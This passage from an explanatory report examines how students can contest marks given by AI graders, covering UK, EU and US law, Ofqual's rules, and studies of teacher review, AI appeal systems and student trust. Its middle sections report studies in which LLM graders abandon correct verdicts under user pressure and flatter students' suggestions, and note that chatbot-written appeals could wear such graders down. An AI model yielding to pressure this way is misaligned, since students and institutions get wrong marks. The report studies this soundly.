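If the essay student is back in England, different rules apply. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

The new rules define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and they no longer prohibit most significant decisions of this kind. A university can let software decide a mark if it tells the student about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, which might include a reflective essay in which a student describes her illness.

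An English student therefore has a weaker objection to automated marking than a Dublin student, who can argue that it was unlawful. But the English student's right to contest the mark is more certain, because it doesn't depend on whether the university relied on contract, consent or a statute.

The safeguards contain no exception for academic judgment. If an LLM marked a student's essay and no person was meaningfully involved, the university couldn't refuse to hear her argument about evidence on the ground that such arguments are never allowed. It would have to let her put her case to a person, who could still uphold the mark.

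The law here is as unclear as the EU rules about how much a lecturer must do for her involvement to be meaningful. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts, which could settle, for example, whether opening an essay for 40 seconds is enough.

The student should be able to see the comments on her work, but under an exemption in UK data protection law, exam candidates have no right to a copy of what they wrote. If the exemption covers essays, it may do little harm to a student who has her own copy, but it could prevent her from checking the file the software read. If she requests her marks before the university announces the results, it can delay its answer until five months after the request or 40 days after the announcement, whichever comes first. The deadline for an appeal may fall before then.

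Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to provide a way to make data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days. Students can use this route separately from an academic appeal, but a complaint about how the university handled their data won't pause the time limit for an appeal.

### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

Exam boards in England face a stricter rule. In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all the organisations it regulates to confirm that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its existing rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that it takes a precautionary view of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how marks are produced. Better software could ease those concerns, but the requirement for human judgement will remain unless Ofqual changes its rules.

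The requirement for human judgement comes from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications quotes in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Because the definition includes reviews, a board that used AI to help mark an exam presumably couldn't leave the review of a challenged mark to AI alone. The notice also applies the rule to work marked by schools and colleges for a regulated qualification, so a teacher can't leave assessed coursework to a chatbot.

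Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 with more emphasis on innovation and growth. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* quotes Ofqual's announcement as saying that "our regulatory approach remains the same". The ban on AI as the sole marker therefore still stands.

The rule against marking by AI alone doesn't apply to university degrees, homework or mock exams. It also doesn't give pupils a right of their own, because Ofqual enforces it against the exam boards. But a board that let AI mark a paper alone would have broken the marking rules, and that is much easier to prove in an appeal than that an essay deserved a different mark.

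### Student records and AI laws in the United States

American colleges and schools that receive federal education funds must follow the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. A college student can inspect her education records, and the college must show them to her within 45 days. If she thinks a record is inaccurate or misleading, she can ask the college to amend it. If the college refuses, she can get a hearing before someone without a direct interest in the outcome, who may be an official of the same college. If she loses, she can add a statement to the record explaining why she disagrees.

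FERPA lets a student challenge only how the college recorded a mark. In *Tarka v. Cunningham* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a student couldn't use the Act to dispute the grade a professor had decided to give him. The essay student could get the 10 on her record changed to 11. She could also ask the college to correct the statement that she cited four sources, though it might then leave the 2 in place, as a European university might after correcting a comment. She couldn't use FERPA to dispute her evidence mark or the six-source rule. The Supreme Court also decided in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students can't sue to enforce the Act.

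Some states have gone further with laws about automated decisions. Colorado passed the best known in 2024. It covered decisions with a significant effect on access to education and gave people a chance to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Even the original might not have covered a mark for one essay, unless failing the essay meant the student lost her place or her degree.

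California's new privacy rules on automated decisions have the same compliance date. They cover significant decisions about admission, expulsion, and credentials such as degrees and diplomas. People will be able to find out how a business used the technology in a decision about them and, in many cases, opt out. For some decisions, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

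The California rules define human involvement unusually precisely. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A lecturer who sees only a spreadsheet of AI marks wouldn't meet this requirement, because the essays are relevant information. The rules apply only to businesses, so they could help a student at a large for-profit college but not one at a public or non-profit university.

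From 2026, an Illinois law stops community colleges from using AI instead of an instructor as the sole source of teaching on a course. Instructors may still use AI as an aid, and the law doesn't give students a way to challenge marks.

### What professional and ethical standards add

Students can't usually enforce professional standards, but they can point to them when a university claims that its process is good enough. The most detailed are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education.

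The 2014 edition asks organisations that use algorithms to score complex answers to document what answers at each score level look like, the theory and evidence that support the algorithm, and how accurate the scoring is. A student would need this information to argue that the software marks badly in general. The edition also says that test takers should have a reasonable way to resolve challenges to the scoring and should be told their options. If an organisation finds a material error, it should send corrected scores to everyone known to have received the wrong ones, which few of the legal rights require. A student who wins her appeal may already have lost a job offer because an employer saw the old mark.

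UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, is much more general but contains a good short description of a fair challenge. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision. An appeals office that can only pass messages to the software supplier wouldn't meet this standard. The recommendation isn't binding, and governments must decide how to put it into practice.

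One of the five principles in the UK government's 2023 policy paper on AI regulation is "contestability and redress", which means that people should be able, where appropriate, to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm. The government left regulators to apply the principle within their existing powers and didn't put it into law. In its 2024 paper, Ofqual connects the principle with two of its objectives, fairness for students and the validity of qualifications, but doesn't create a new ground of appeal.

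The professional standards cover validity, which the law mostly does not. A test is valid for a purpose if evidence and theory support interpreting its scores in the way that purpose requires, and under the American standards, those who design and use tests should supply that support. Data protection law gives the essay student no argument against the six-source rule, because the software applied the university's own criterion. Under the testing standards, she could ask what the number of sources is supposed to measure and whether it measures that in an essay about a single novel.

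## Who reviews the challenge

Most of the rights and rules described so far end with a person reviewing the software's mark. The review helps the student only if that person corrects wrong marks.

### Teachers and the wrong 5

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether teachers do this. Their experiment was preregistered, meaning that they filed their plan publicly in advance. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, already marked 5 out of 10. The 5 was wrong, and a list under the exercise made this easy to see by labelling each of the five answers correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8. Others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2. At random, teachers read that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given the 5. Each teacher then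 gave her own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

| | Average gap if a colleague gave the 5 | Average gap if AI gave the 5 | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 was too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| The 5 was too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers thought the mark came from AI, after adjusting for differences between the teachers such as subject, county and experience. Without that adjustment, the gap was about 14% larger.

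The label made no detectable difference when the mark was too generous. This estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, the effect of the label differed significantly between harsh and generous marks. The result for harsh marks matters more for appeals, since few students complain that a mark is too high.

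The existing mark seems to have influenced teachers more than the label saying who gave it. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh 5 still left nearly half of the three-mark error in place, even though they had the list of correct answers. However, the experiment had no group that saw the exercise without a mark, so it can't show how much of the remaining error was due to the 5.

### Why teachers might defer to a harsh AI

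After giving their marks, the teachers rated the original grader on qualities such as ability, fairness and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the extra gap under harsh AI marks, and perceived responsibility for 47%. These figures add up to more than 100% because they were estimated separately and overlap. The researchers suggest that strictness makes a grader look competent, so teachers let a harsh AI mark stand. When the AI's marks were generous, teachers' low opinion of it led them to correct the marks.

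This explanation is shaky because teachers gave the ratings after the marks and may have been justifying what they had just done. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both the harsh and the generous cases, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to AI because it seemed more able. The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* also looks too strong, because the teachers said they trusted the AI less, even though they corrected its harsh marks less.

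The extra gap was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, were confident with technology or taught humanities. The differences between groups are uncertain, but the humanities result would be worrying for essay marking if it held up. The researchers are developing a course to train teachers to question AI marks.

### What a vignette leaves out

The experiment used vignettes, which are short invented cases. The median teacher finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes, and nobody's degree depended on the answers. Goulas and colleagues point out that real marking is more ambiguous, which might make teachers rely on the AI more or think harder for themselves.

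The main limitation for appeals is that no student had complained. A lecturer reviewing the essay student's referencing mark would have a list of six sources in front of her and know that someone thought the software had miscounted. That might be enough to overcome her attachment to the software's mark. But she might also resent the complaint, or feel loyal to a system her department had just bought.

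The teachers also saw no reasons for the 5. In a follow-up trial, registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), the same researchers planned to give some teachers no AI mark, some an AI mark, and some an AI mark with details of the task and a one-sentence reason. Some of the marks would be wrong. The trial should show whether explanations help teachers reject bad marks or make those marks more persuasive, but the registry entry has no results yet.

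In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They conclude that it is usually better to give a case to a person alone or to the AI alone than to a person assisted by AI. Teachers made the opposite mistake and gave the software too much weight, but both groups were bad at combining its output with their own judgment.

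### Marking in parallel

One remedy is to hide the software's mark until the reviewer has decided on her own. Williamson calls this marking in parallel. It keeps the reviewer from anchoring on the software's mark, and if the two marks differ widely, the answer goes to someone else.

It also creates new work. Whoever settles a disagreement must be able to judge which kinds of mistakes people and software each tend to make. Williamson adds that exam boards would have to monitor whether disagreements were more common for some groups of students, perhaps because of how they write.

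A disagreement doesn't show which mark is right, either. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a second AI, Claude Fable 5, re-marked 40 exams that students had taken as conversations with a chatbot. It gave the same grade as the original software in only 35% of cases and was within one grade in 80%. The two may have differed partly because the original software graded each conversation as it went along, while Claude read it all at the end. But the two researchers also re-marked ten of the exams without seeing the software's grades, and they disagreed with each other by two grades on one exam. Their main disagreement was about the marking standard, specifically how strictly to credit knowledge that students had shown without prompting.

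### What each kind of review costs

Williamson recognises that meaningful human review tends to use up the time the software was supposed to save. She leaves open how much human involvement is enough.

Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of a lecturer who sets a 1,500-word essay for 50 students, reads each essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on it. She reads 75,000 words and writes 10,000. If she has to read every essay to review its mark properly, software can only save her the writing.

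*AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* concludes from randomised trials that AI makes instructors much more productive at grading short answers, because its marks differ very little from theirs on average. But an individual student's mark can still be badly wrong when the average difference is small.

This example uses the same 1,000 essays as before. It assumes that reading and marking each essay takes 15 minutes and writing the comments takes five, though software writes the comments in every design except the first. Reviewing a challenge is assumed to take 20 minutes.

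| Design | Hours | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturers do all the marking | 333 | The lecturer's own |
| Sign-off: a lecturer reads every essay with the software's mark in view | 250 | Those she accepts because of anchoring |
| Blind second mark: a lecturer marks every essay without seeing the software's mark, and a colleague reads it if the two marks are in different degree classes | About 375 | Those where both marks are wrong in the same way, and small ones |
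| Sampling: a lecturer reads one essay in 20 | 13 | Most errors in individual essays |
| Review only on appeal, if 5% of students challenge | 17 | Those that nobody challenges |

The blind second mark takes more time than using no software. OpRaise found that AI and human markers put more than half of the essays in different degree classes, so the colleague would have to read over 500 of them. The department could save time by tolerating larger differences, but then it would miss more errors.

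Sign-off takes less time, and much less if the lecturer doesn't really read the essays. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the model proposes scores and feedback and the instructor remains responsible for the final grade. Being responsible for a mark doesn't guarantee that she will notice when it is wrong. A department could have her read only the essays that the software is likely to mark badly, but Williamson warns that the students whose essays she read would in practice face slightly different criteria from everyone else.

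Sampling finds common faults well but often misses rare ones. If the software miscounts the sources in 10 of the 1,000 essays, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including any of them. Williamson also asks what should happen when a sample turns up a bad mark that nobody can explain. An exam board might then have to re-mark everything, which would cost much more than checking the sample.

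Review on appeal focuses reviewers' effort on marking that students think is wrong. In the bioinformatics course described in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), students could ask for a manual review of their grades at any time. The weakness of this design is that it depends on students to find errors and speak up.

The department would have time for blind marking if it used it only for appeals. The reviewer could first read the essay and the rubric, and write down every mark she would consider defensible for evidence. She would then see the software's 2 and the student's argument for a 3. If she had written "3 or 4", the department would have to change the 2. If she had written "2 or 3", a department that followed the exam boards' rule would keep it. Adding this to a sample of one in 20 would take about 30 hours, but software alone would still decide most marks,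 which Ofqual doesn't allow at exam boards.

### An AI that argues about the mark

A university could save even those 17 hours by letting software review the challenges. *My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known design, CAELF, a three-stage system built to let students dispute marks in conversation.

It begins with a discussion between two copies of an LLM acting as teaching assistants, one prompted to lean towards positive feedback and the other towards negative. Each assesses the essay against the rubric, and then they respond to each other for two rounds.

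Next, an LLM playing the teacher picks out the arguments they made and works out which ones attack which. Ordinary software then applies a formal rule to decide which arguments to accept. An acceptable set must meet these conditions:

- No argument in the set attacks another.
- If an argument outside the set attacks one inside it, something in the set attacks the outsider back.
- The set includes every argument that it defends in this way.

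If several sets qualify, the teacher takes the largest. It uses the accepted arguments to decide the mark and write the feedback.

In the last stage, the student replies. The assistants discuss her objection, the software adds any new arguments, and the teacher decides again.

Here is how this might work for the essay student's evidence mark. Suppose the discussion produces three arguments:

- A: The essay describes its sources without questioning them.
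- B: One page weighs two sources against each other. (This attacks A.)
- C: That page only summarises the two sources. (This attacks B.)

Nothing attacks C, so the software accepts it. C defeats B, which was the only attack on A, so A stands too. The accepted set is A and C, and she gets a 2. She then objects:

- D: The page explains which source is more reliable, and why. (This attacks C.)

Now nothing attacks D. D defeats C, so B is accepted again, and B defeats A. The accepted set is B and D, so her mark should go up.

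Unlike a paragraph of comments, this shows her exactly which claim she has to defeat. But the formal rule only works out what follows from the arguments. LLMs still supply the arguments and decide which ones attack which. If D were false and neither assistant noticed, no argument would attack it and her mark would rise anyway.

### How well it held up

Hong and colleagues tested CAELF on 500 essays, each marked from 0 to 2 on four criteria. Four people skilled in labelling student essays had agreed on the right marks. Another LLM played the student and had instructions to dispute every mark, right or wrong. CAELF ran on a small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the fairest comparison is with that model on its own:

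| Criterion | Correct marks kept: CAELF | Correct marks kept: GPT-4o-mini | Wrong marks corrected: CAELF | Wrong marks corrected: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 80% | 39% | 58% | 35% |
| Evidence | 92% | 33% | 39% | 18% |
| Position | 88% | 21% | 51% | 42% |
| Conclusion | 76% | 13% | 23% | 20% |

GPT-4o-mini on its own changed most of its correct marks after a single objection. CAELF kept most of its correct marks and still corrected more mistakes than GPT-4o-mini did, so it wasn't simply rejecting every objection.

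The exact figures need caution because they don't fit together. CAELF got 48% of the marks for "issue" right at first. If it kept 80% of those and corrected 58% of the rest, it should have ended with about 68% right, but Hong and colleagues report 51%. On "conclusion", its accuracy fell from 76% to 63% after the objections, so it would have been more accurate had it ignored them all. An LLM told to object may also argue quite differently from a student who believes she is right.

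### What has followed

Later systems have developed the debate between agents more than the student's part in it. In *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025), several LLM graders debate a mark, and a separate check can reject the result and make them try again. In one example, only one of the three graders recognised a wrong answer at first, but they reached the right grade in the second debate. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) describes agents that examine an essay's claim, grounds and reasoning before another agent agrees with the score or argues for a higher or lower one, whereas earlier designs usually told that agent to disagree. Such debates may improve the first mark, but they don't give the student a way to dispute it.

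An LLM has answered students' challenges to their marks at Gebze Technical University in Turkey. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, used LLMs to mark about 850 quiz and exam papers from a programming course. Students could object through an online form. An LLM then received the question, the rubric, the student's answer, the original assessment and the objection, and wrote a reply.

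Students submitted 185 appeals, and 137 of them (74%) changed the mark. The average mark on the appealed papers rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100, an average gain of about 17 marks per successful appeal. By comparison, about one in four challenged grades changes in England's school exams.

These figures could mean that the original marking was very poor and the appeals corrected it. For example, students complained of getting no marks for partly correct answers. The figures could also mean that the LLM gave marks to almost anyone who asked. To find out, someone would have had to re-mark a sample of the appealed papers without seeing the original or revised marks, and Aytutuldu and colleagues report no such check.

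### How easily an AI marker gives way

There are good reasons to suspect the second explanation. Kim and Khashabi (2025, *Challenging the Evaluator*) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers, about half of which were right. When the challenger named another answer, such as C, without giving a reason, the models switched 84.5% of the time on average. Even when their first answer was right, they gave it up 75.7% of the time.

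How the challenge was presented also mattered. A full argument for the other answer persuaded the models 56.1% of the time when it came as a user's reply, but they chose the challenger's answer 43.6% of the time when they compared the two side by side. The side-by-side comparison also improved their accuracy the most. Kim and Khashabi therefore suggest presenting a disagreement to the model as a fresh comparison in a new session. A university could easily do this by giving the model both readings of the essay without saying which one came from the student.

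Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave steady verdicts when asked neutrally to reconsider, but reversed 49% of their decisions when a challenge favoured the answer they had rejected. Of those reversals, 64% were harmful. Claims that experts disagreed changed verdicts more effectively than reasons did. In another test, the challenge favoured an answer chosen without regard to the model's first verdict. About 19% of verdicts changed, but the models moved towards the favoured answer no more than they did after a neutral request, so the pressure seems mainly to have made their verdicts less stable.

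Newer models have the same problem. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI. The models changed their verdicts 25% to 71% of the time under scripted objections, and 62% to 91% of the time when another LLM adapted its objections to the conversation over ten turns. More than half of the changes were away from the right answer, rising to 70% with the adaptive LLM.

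The Meta researchers didn't test how often people would give way under the same pressure, and none of their cases was student work. They also deliberately chose hard cases, which raised the rates for scripted objections, but appeals often concern borderline marks too. The study could understate the problem for marking, because the researchers counted a change only if the verdict moved by at least two points on a five-point scale. If an AI raised the essay student's evidence mark from 2 to 3 because she insisted, they wouldn't have counted it.

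Studies may overstate how often models give way, because researchers often use another LLM to decide whether a model did so. *FIGS* (2026) repeated one such test with a newer LLM making that decision, and the number of answers flagged fell from 93 to 40 out of 400, although the answers were identical. The older LLM had wrongly flagged some models that kept to a correct position but phrased it differently. Such errors don't account for the Meta results, where a change of verdict is easier to recognise, but they are a reason to distrust any single percentage.

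The Meta study also found that verdicts were most likely to change in cases where the nine models had disagreed before anyone objected. A university could therefore have several models mark an essay and send any appeal straight to a person if the marks differed widely.

### When a chatbot writes the appeal

Students can use AI in their appeals too. Boymal (2025), in *What happens when AI writes the appeal*, describes a polite email to a colleague in which a student defended their work in great detail against every criterion in the rubric. He suspects that AI wrote it. He worries that students will come to treat feedback as a problem to solve rather than as expert advice, and that universities will respond by using AI to evaluate AI-written appeals.

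The worry about volume is understandable, because a chatbot can write a 1,500-word appeal in less than a minute, and a lecturer then has to read it and check each claim against the essay. Chatbots may also encourage hopeless appeals, since a student who asks one whether she deserved a 3 may well be told that she did. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that five LLMs in a simulated educational setting tended to change their answers to match what the student suggested.

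Gaming is a bigger danger if an AI also reviews the appeal. A chatbot that rewrites a student's objections until they succeed works much like the adaptive LLM in the Meta study, which changed verdicts most effectively and was also the most likely to make them wrong. A human reviewer is probably harder to wear down, if only because she can end the exchange.

An appeal that follows the rubric line by line is acceptable, and advocates of explicit criteria say a rubric makes such appeals possible. If the chatbot writes that the essay cites six sources and lists them, it doesn't matter who wrote the sentence, because the lecturer can count the sources in the essay.

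Some of Boymal's remedies would make marks harder to contest. He suggests adding holistic criteria, which are harder to satisfy by formula, and replacing comments such as "Lacks depth" with questions that make students think. Such questions may teach better, but they contain no claim about the essay that the student could dispute. He also wonders whether students who appeal should have to explain what they learned.

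A better defence would be a short form. For each mark she disputes, the student would name the criterion, point to the passage and state the error in no more than 100 words. This would limit how much the reviewer has to read and remove most of the advantage of polished prose.

The best argument for AI-written appeals is that they help students who would otherwise stay silent. Boymal himself cites the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's point that institutions reward people who understand their codes and expectations. A student whose parents went to university may know what a ground of appeal is and how to sound reasonable while complaining. A chatbot can give the same help to a student who has nobody to ask, or who is writing in her second language. If universities banned such help, students with articulate friends and relatives would keep their advantage. Chatbots won't remove every inequality,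 since some students will pay for better models, and a student still has to know that she can appeal.

It is unknown whether this is happening. Boymal doesn't report how many appeals AI has written or who sends them. Aytutuldu and colleagues report that the Gebze course had 84 men and 18 women, but not how many of each appealed, or whether a few students sent most of the 185 appeals. The appeals do seem to have come mostly from students with low marks. The appealed final exams had an average mark of 31, while the two AI models' averages for the whole class were 36 and 44.

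Universities are well placed to find out, because they know who appeals and who wins. They could compare those students with classmates who had similar marks and didn't appeal. Publishing the results for the years before and after chatbots became common could show whether AI has led new groups of students to appeal or only increased appeals from the same groups.

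## Students' trust in AI-supported grading

Whether a student challenges a mark depends partly on what she thinks of the marking. She may never look for a mistake if she trusts the software completely, or may not bother to report one she finds if she thinks the university won't listen. Researchers have asked students many questions about AI marking, but the answers are easy to misread because the questions measure different things.

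### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust here is a student's belief that she can rely on the software's marks or comments. Perceived fairness is her judgement that the marking treats her and her classmates as it should. Acceptance is her willingness to have her work marked this way, for example by taking a course that uses AI marking.

Trustworthiness isn't an attitude at all. Software is trustworthy if it marks well enough to deserve her trust, whatever she thinks of it.

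Before the essay student read her comments, she might have wrongly trusted the software to count her sources. She might also have thought it fair, since it marked everyone in the class, but still avoided other courses that used it because she wanted a lecturer to read what she wrote. A questionnaire can record all these attitudes, but somebody has to check the marks to find out whether the attitudes are justified.

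### Surveys of students

In the largest survey, which was about feedback rather than marks, Michael Henderson and colleagues questioned students at four Australian universities who already used generative AI for their studies. Of the 6,960 who answered a question about feedback, 49.7% had asked AI for some. Student Voice's *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more* reports that 3,328 of these users compared the two sources. Of those, 90.5% rated teachers' feedback somewhat or very trustworthy, and 60.1% rated AI feedback that way. Glessmer (2025) notes in *How and why do students use GenAI feedback?* that more than four-fifths still found each kind helpful.

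Many students, then, find AI comments helpful without trusting them. That is reasonable for feedback, because students can ignore a bad suggestion. They have no such choice with a bad mark, so these figures probably overstate how many students would trust AI to give one. The figures also come only from students who had chosen to use AI feedback. *GenAI vs teachers* (Buckingham Shum and Girdler, 2025) reports that doubts about quality and trustworthiness were among the main reasons other students gave for not using it.

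Buckingham Shum, who worked on the survey, and Girdler add that very few of the students would have used AI that drew on their own course materials, which might have changed their answers. Some students also felt that asking AI for feedback was less risky than asking a teacher. Students who feel this way will probably find it even harder to tell a teacher that a mark is wrong.

Average ratings can hide a lot of disagreement among students. In *Clusters of student perceptions of AI-assisted grading*, Bello (2026) surveyed 142 marketing undergraduates and used cluster analysis to group those with similar answers into Enthusiasts, Pragmatists and Skeptics. The groups differed in their willingness to rely on AI feedback, how fair they thought algorithmic grading was, and how much they expected the instructor to be involved. Cluster analysis can find groups in almost any set of answers, so another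 class might not divide in the same way. Still, the study gives departments a reason to look beyond an average rating, even one of 4 out of 5. Most students might be very satisfied while a few are very dissatisfied, and those few might be the ones with wrong marks.

In *An Experiment of AI-Based Assessment* (2024), students wrote a short essay, had an AI tool evaluate it, and then answered separate questions about trust, benefits and whether they intended to use such tools. Students who thought AI grading was less effective than a teacher's feedback trusted it less. How much they liked using technology in general made no significant difference to their trust in the tool or to the benefits they saw in it.

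### AI marking in two courses

Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026), in *Humanizing AI Grading*, showed 27 computer science students an AI's assessment of their own final projects, whereas surveys about AI marking in general leave students to imagine it. Teaching assistants had already marked the projects. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same rubric and a description of the course, and the teaching assistants then sent students its assessment with a survey.

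On a five-point scale, students gave the AI's grading an average of 4.2 for fairness and 4.03 for trust. But when they compared the AI's feedback with the assistants', 60% thought the assistants' was fairer and 55% trusted it more, while 57% preferred the AI's for clarity. With only 27 students, 60% is about 16 people, so the comparison is fragile, but it shows that a high rating means little when students have nothing to compare the AI with.

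The AI's marks didn't count, which must have made it easier for students to be generous about them. One student reported a mark of 29 out of 68 and listed features of the project that the AI had recorded as missing, including if/else blocks and lists for a mini-game. A written rubric is supposed to make this kind of challenge possible. If the mark had counted, the student could have asked someone to open the project and check for those features.

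Another student preferred the assistants because they were "more aware of what was required that wasn't in the rubric", which suggests that not all students want markers to stick to published criteria. The student saw this awareness as a sign of understanding, but a classmate who lost marks over an unwritten requirement could reasonably call the marking unfair.

*Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes a machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar where AI helped to set marks that counted. The 24 students submitted notebooks, which are documents that combine code, graphs and written analysis. For four assessments, an LLM drafted a rubric from a model solution, instructors checked it, and the LLM marked the notebooks. Instructors then reviewed every score before releasing it. The students knew that AI was involved, and none asked for a regrade.

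Seven students answered a survey after receiving their final grades. Their average ratings were between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5 on a measure that combined fairness and trust with three other qualities, such as the usefulness of the feedback. The combined measure can't show whether students trusted the marks more than they thought them fair. Their average ratings were a little lower, from 3.7 to 4.0, on a separate question about whether they preferred AI-assisted marking to manual marking.

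Hajizada and colleagues say that seven responses are too few to generalise from. The students also saw only scores that an instructor had approved, so they were rating AI and instructors together. They might have felt very differently about the AI's marks alone.

### Telling students how accurate the software is

If students distrust AI marking because they don't understand it, information might help. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment at a large American university, reported in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*. For a little extra credit, students on an introductory programming course explained in plain English what pieces of code did, and a grader based on GPT-4 marked and commented on their explanations.

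The researchers told 74 of the students only that an AI was grading them. The other 81 read that the grader was about as accurate as people, that it judged overall meaning rather than looking for keywords, and that it was occasionally wrong. They took a short quiz on this information. They also saw, beside each exercise, how accurate the grader had been on past answers and how many answers the researchers had tested it on.

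Afterwards, both groups rated a series of statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree):

| Statement | Average with the information | Average without it | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback helped me improve | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I'd like this grader for exam preparation | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| I'd like this grader to mark my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
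| I'd rather wait a week for a person's feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

The information seems to have made students think the grader was more accurate, but it didn't make them more willing to let it mark their exams. Even the first result is shaky, because Orgill and colleagues compared the groups on nine statements. If the information had no effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. The students had also just read how well the grader compared with people and answered a quiz question about it, so some may simply have been repeating what they had read.

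The same software marked both groups, so if the effect is real, students came to trust it more without its becoming any more trustworthy. Whether that extra trust was justified depends on how good the evidence of the software's accuracy was. The researchers aimed for accuracy above 80%, tested on at least 20 answers per question. If a grader gets 16 out of 20 answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A student who is told only the 80% figure, and not the number of answers tested, can't work out how uncertain it is.

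The information was also about the grader in general, not about any student's mark. The essay student could have learned from it how often the software was wrong, but she would still have needed the comment about four sources to know that it was wrong about her essay.

Both groups were fairly willing to have AI mark their exams. Orgill and colleagues suggest this was because students on the course could already appeal to staff to correct a bad result. Staff also checked the marks that a different automatic grader gave in exams. The explanation is plausible and would matter a lot if true, but both groups could appeal, so the experiment can't show whether being able to appeal made students more willing.

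### What students want the human to do

Some students in that experiment wrote that AI marking was fine for practice but that a person should check any marks that counted. Daronkola, Sadeghi and colleagues measured how much such checking matters to students in *Human Oversight and Acceptance of AI-Assisted Assessment Among University Students*. They had 340 university students choose between imaginary marking arrangements that differed in five ways, including who did the marking, how reliable it was and how quickly the results came back. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much of one feature people would give up to get another.

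Having a human marker mattered most to students, and they strongly preferred a combination of human and AI marking. *AI-assisted marking in higher education*, which appears to be a record of the same experiment, reports that they strongly rejected marking by AI alone. Other preferences depended on why they were studying. Those studying for self-development cared more about rich feedback and recognition of creativity, while those just meeting a requirement cared more about speed.

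This evidence is about acceptance, which a university could win without deserving it. Students liked marking that the researchers described as reliable, but Daronkola and colleagues warn that the students were responding to that description, not to tested reliability. "Human and AI" is also a description, and it could cover both a lecturer who reads every essay and one who clicks "approve" without reading any. Even teachers who look at the work often only partly correct a wrong AI mark.

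### Better marks, better opinions

Students' views of a marker also depend on the mark they receive. In *Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems*, Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured perceived fairness in an experiment with 228 college students in South Korea. Students generally preferred human professors to AI graders. Those dissatisfied with the existing system were more open to AI, especially if they received a low grade, but students who received a high grade preferred professors however dissatisfied they were.

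This makes it hard to judge a new marking system by asking students how they like it. If average marks rise by five points after a department brings in AI marking, and fairness ratings rise too, students may be rating the system as fairer only because their marks are higher. To check, the department could ask for ratings before it releases the marks and again afterwards, or compare ratings from students who got similar marks under the old and new systems.

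Riahi and colleagues asked students about the two grades they had received, one from an AI and one from a human assistant. Most students thought the assistants were fairer, even though the AI tended to give higher grades. This preference is more convincing because self-interest would have led students to favor the AI.

### Does a right to appeal raise trust?

Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people judge a decision by how it was made as well as by whether they like the result. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker emphasised people's control over the process, including the chance to put their case. In 1980, Gerald Leventhal listed rules that people use to judge a procedure, such as consistency, accuracy and freedom from bias. Another of his rules is correctability, meaning there is some way to change a bad decision.

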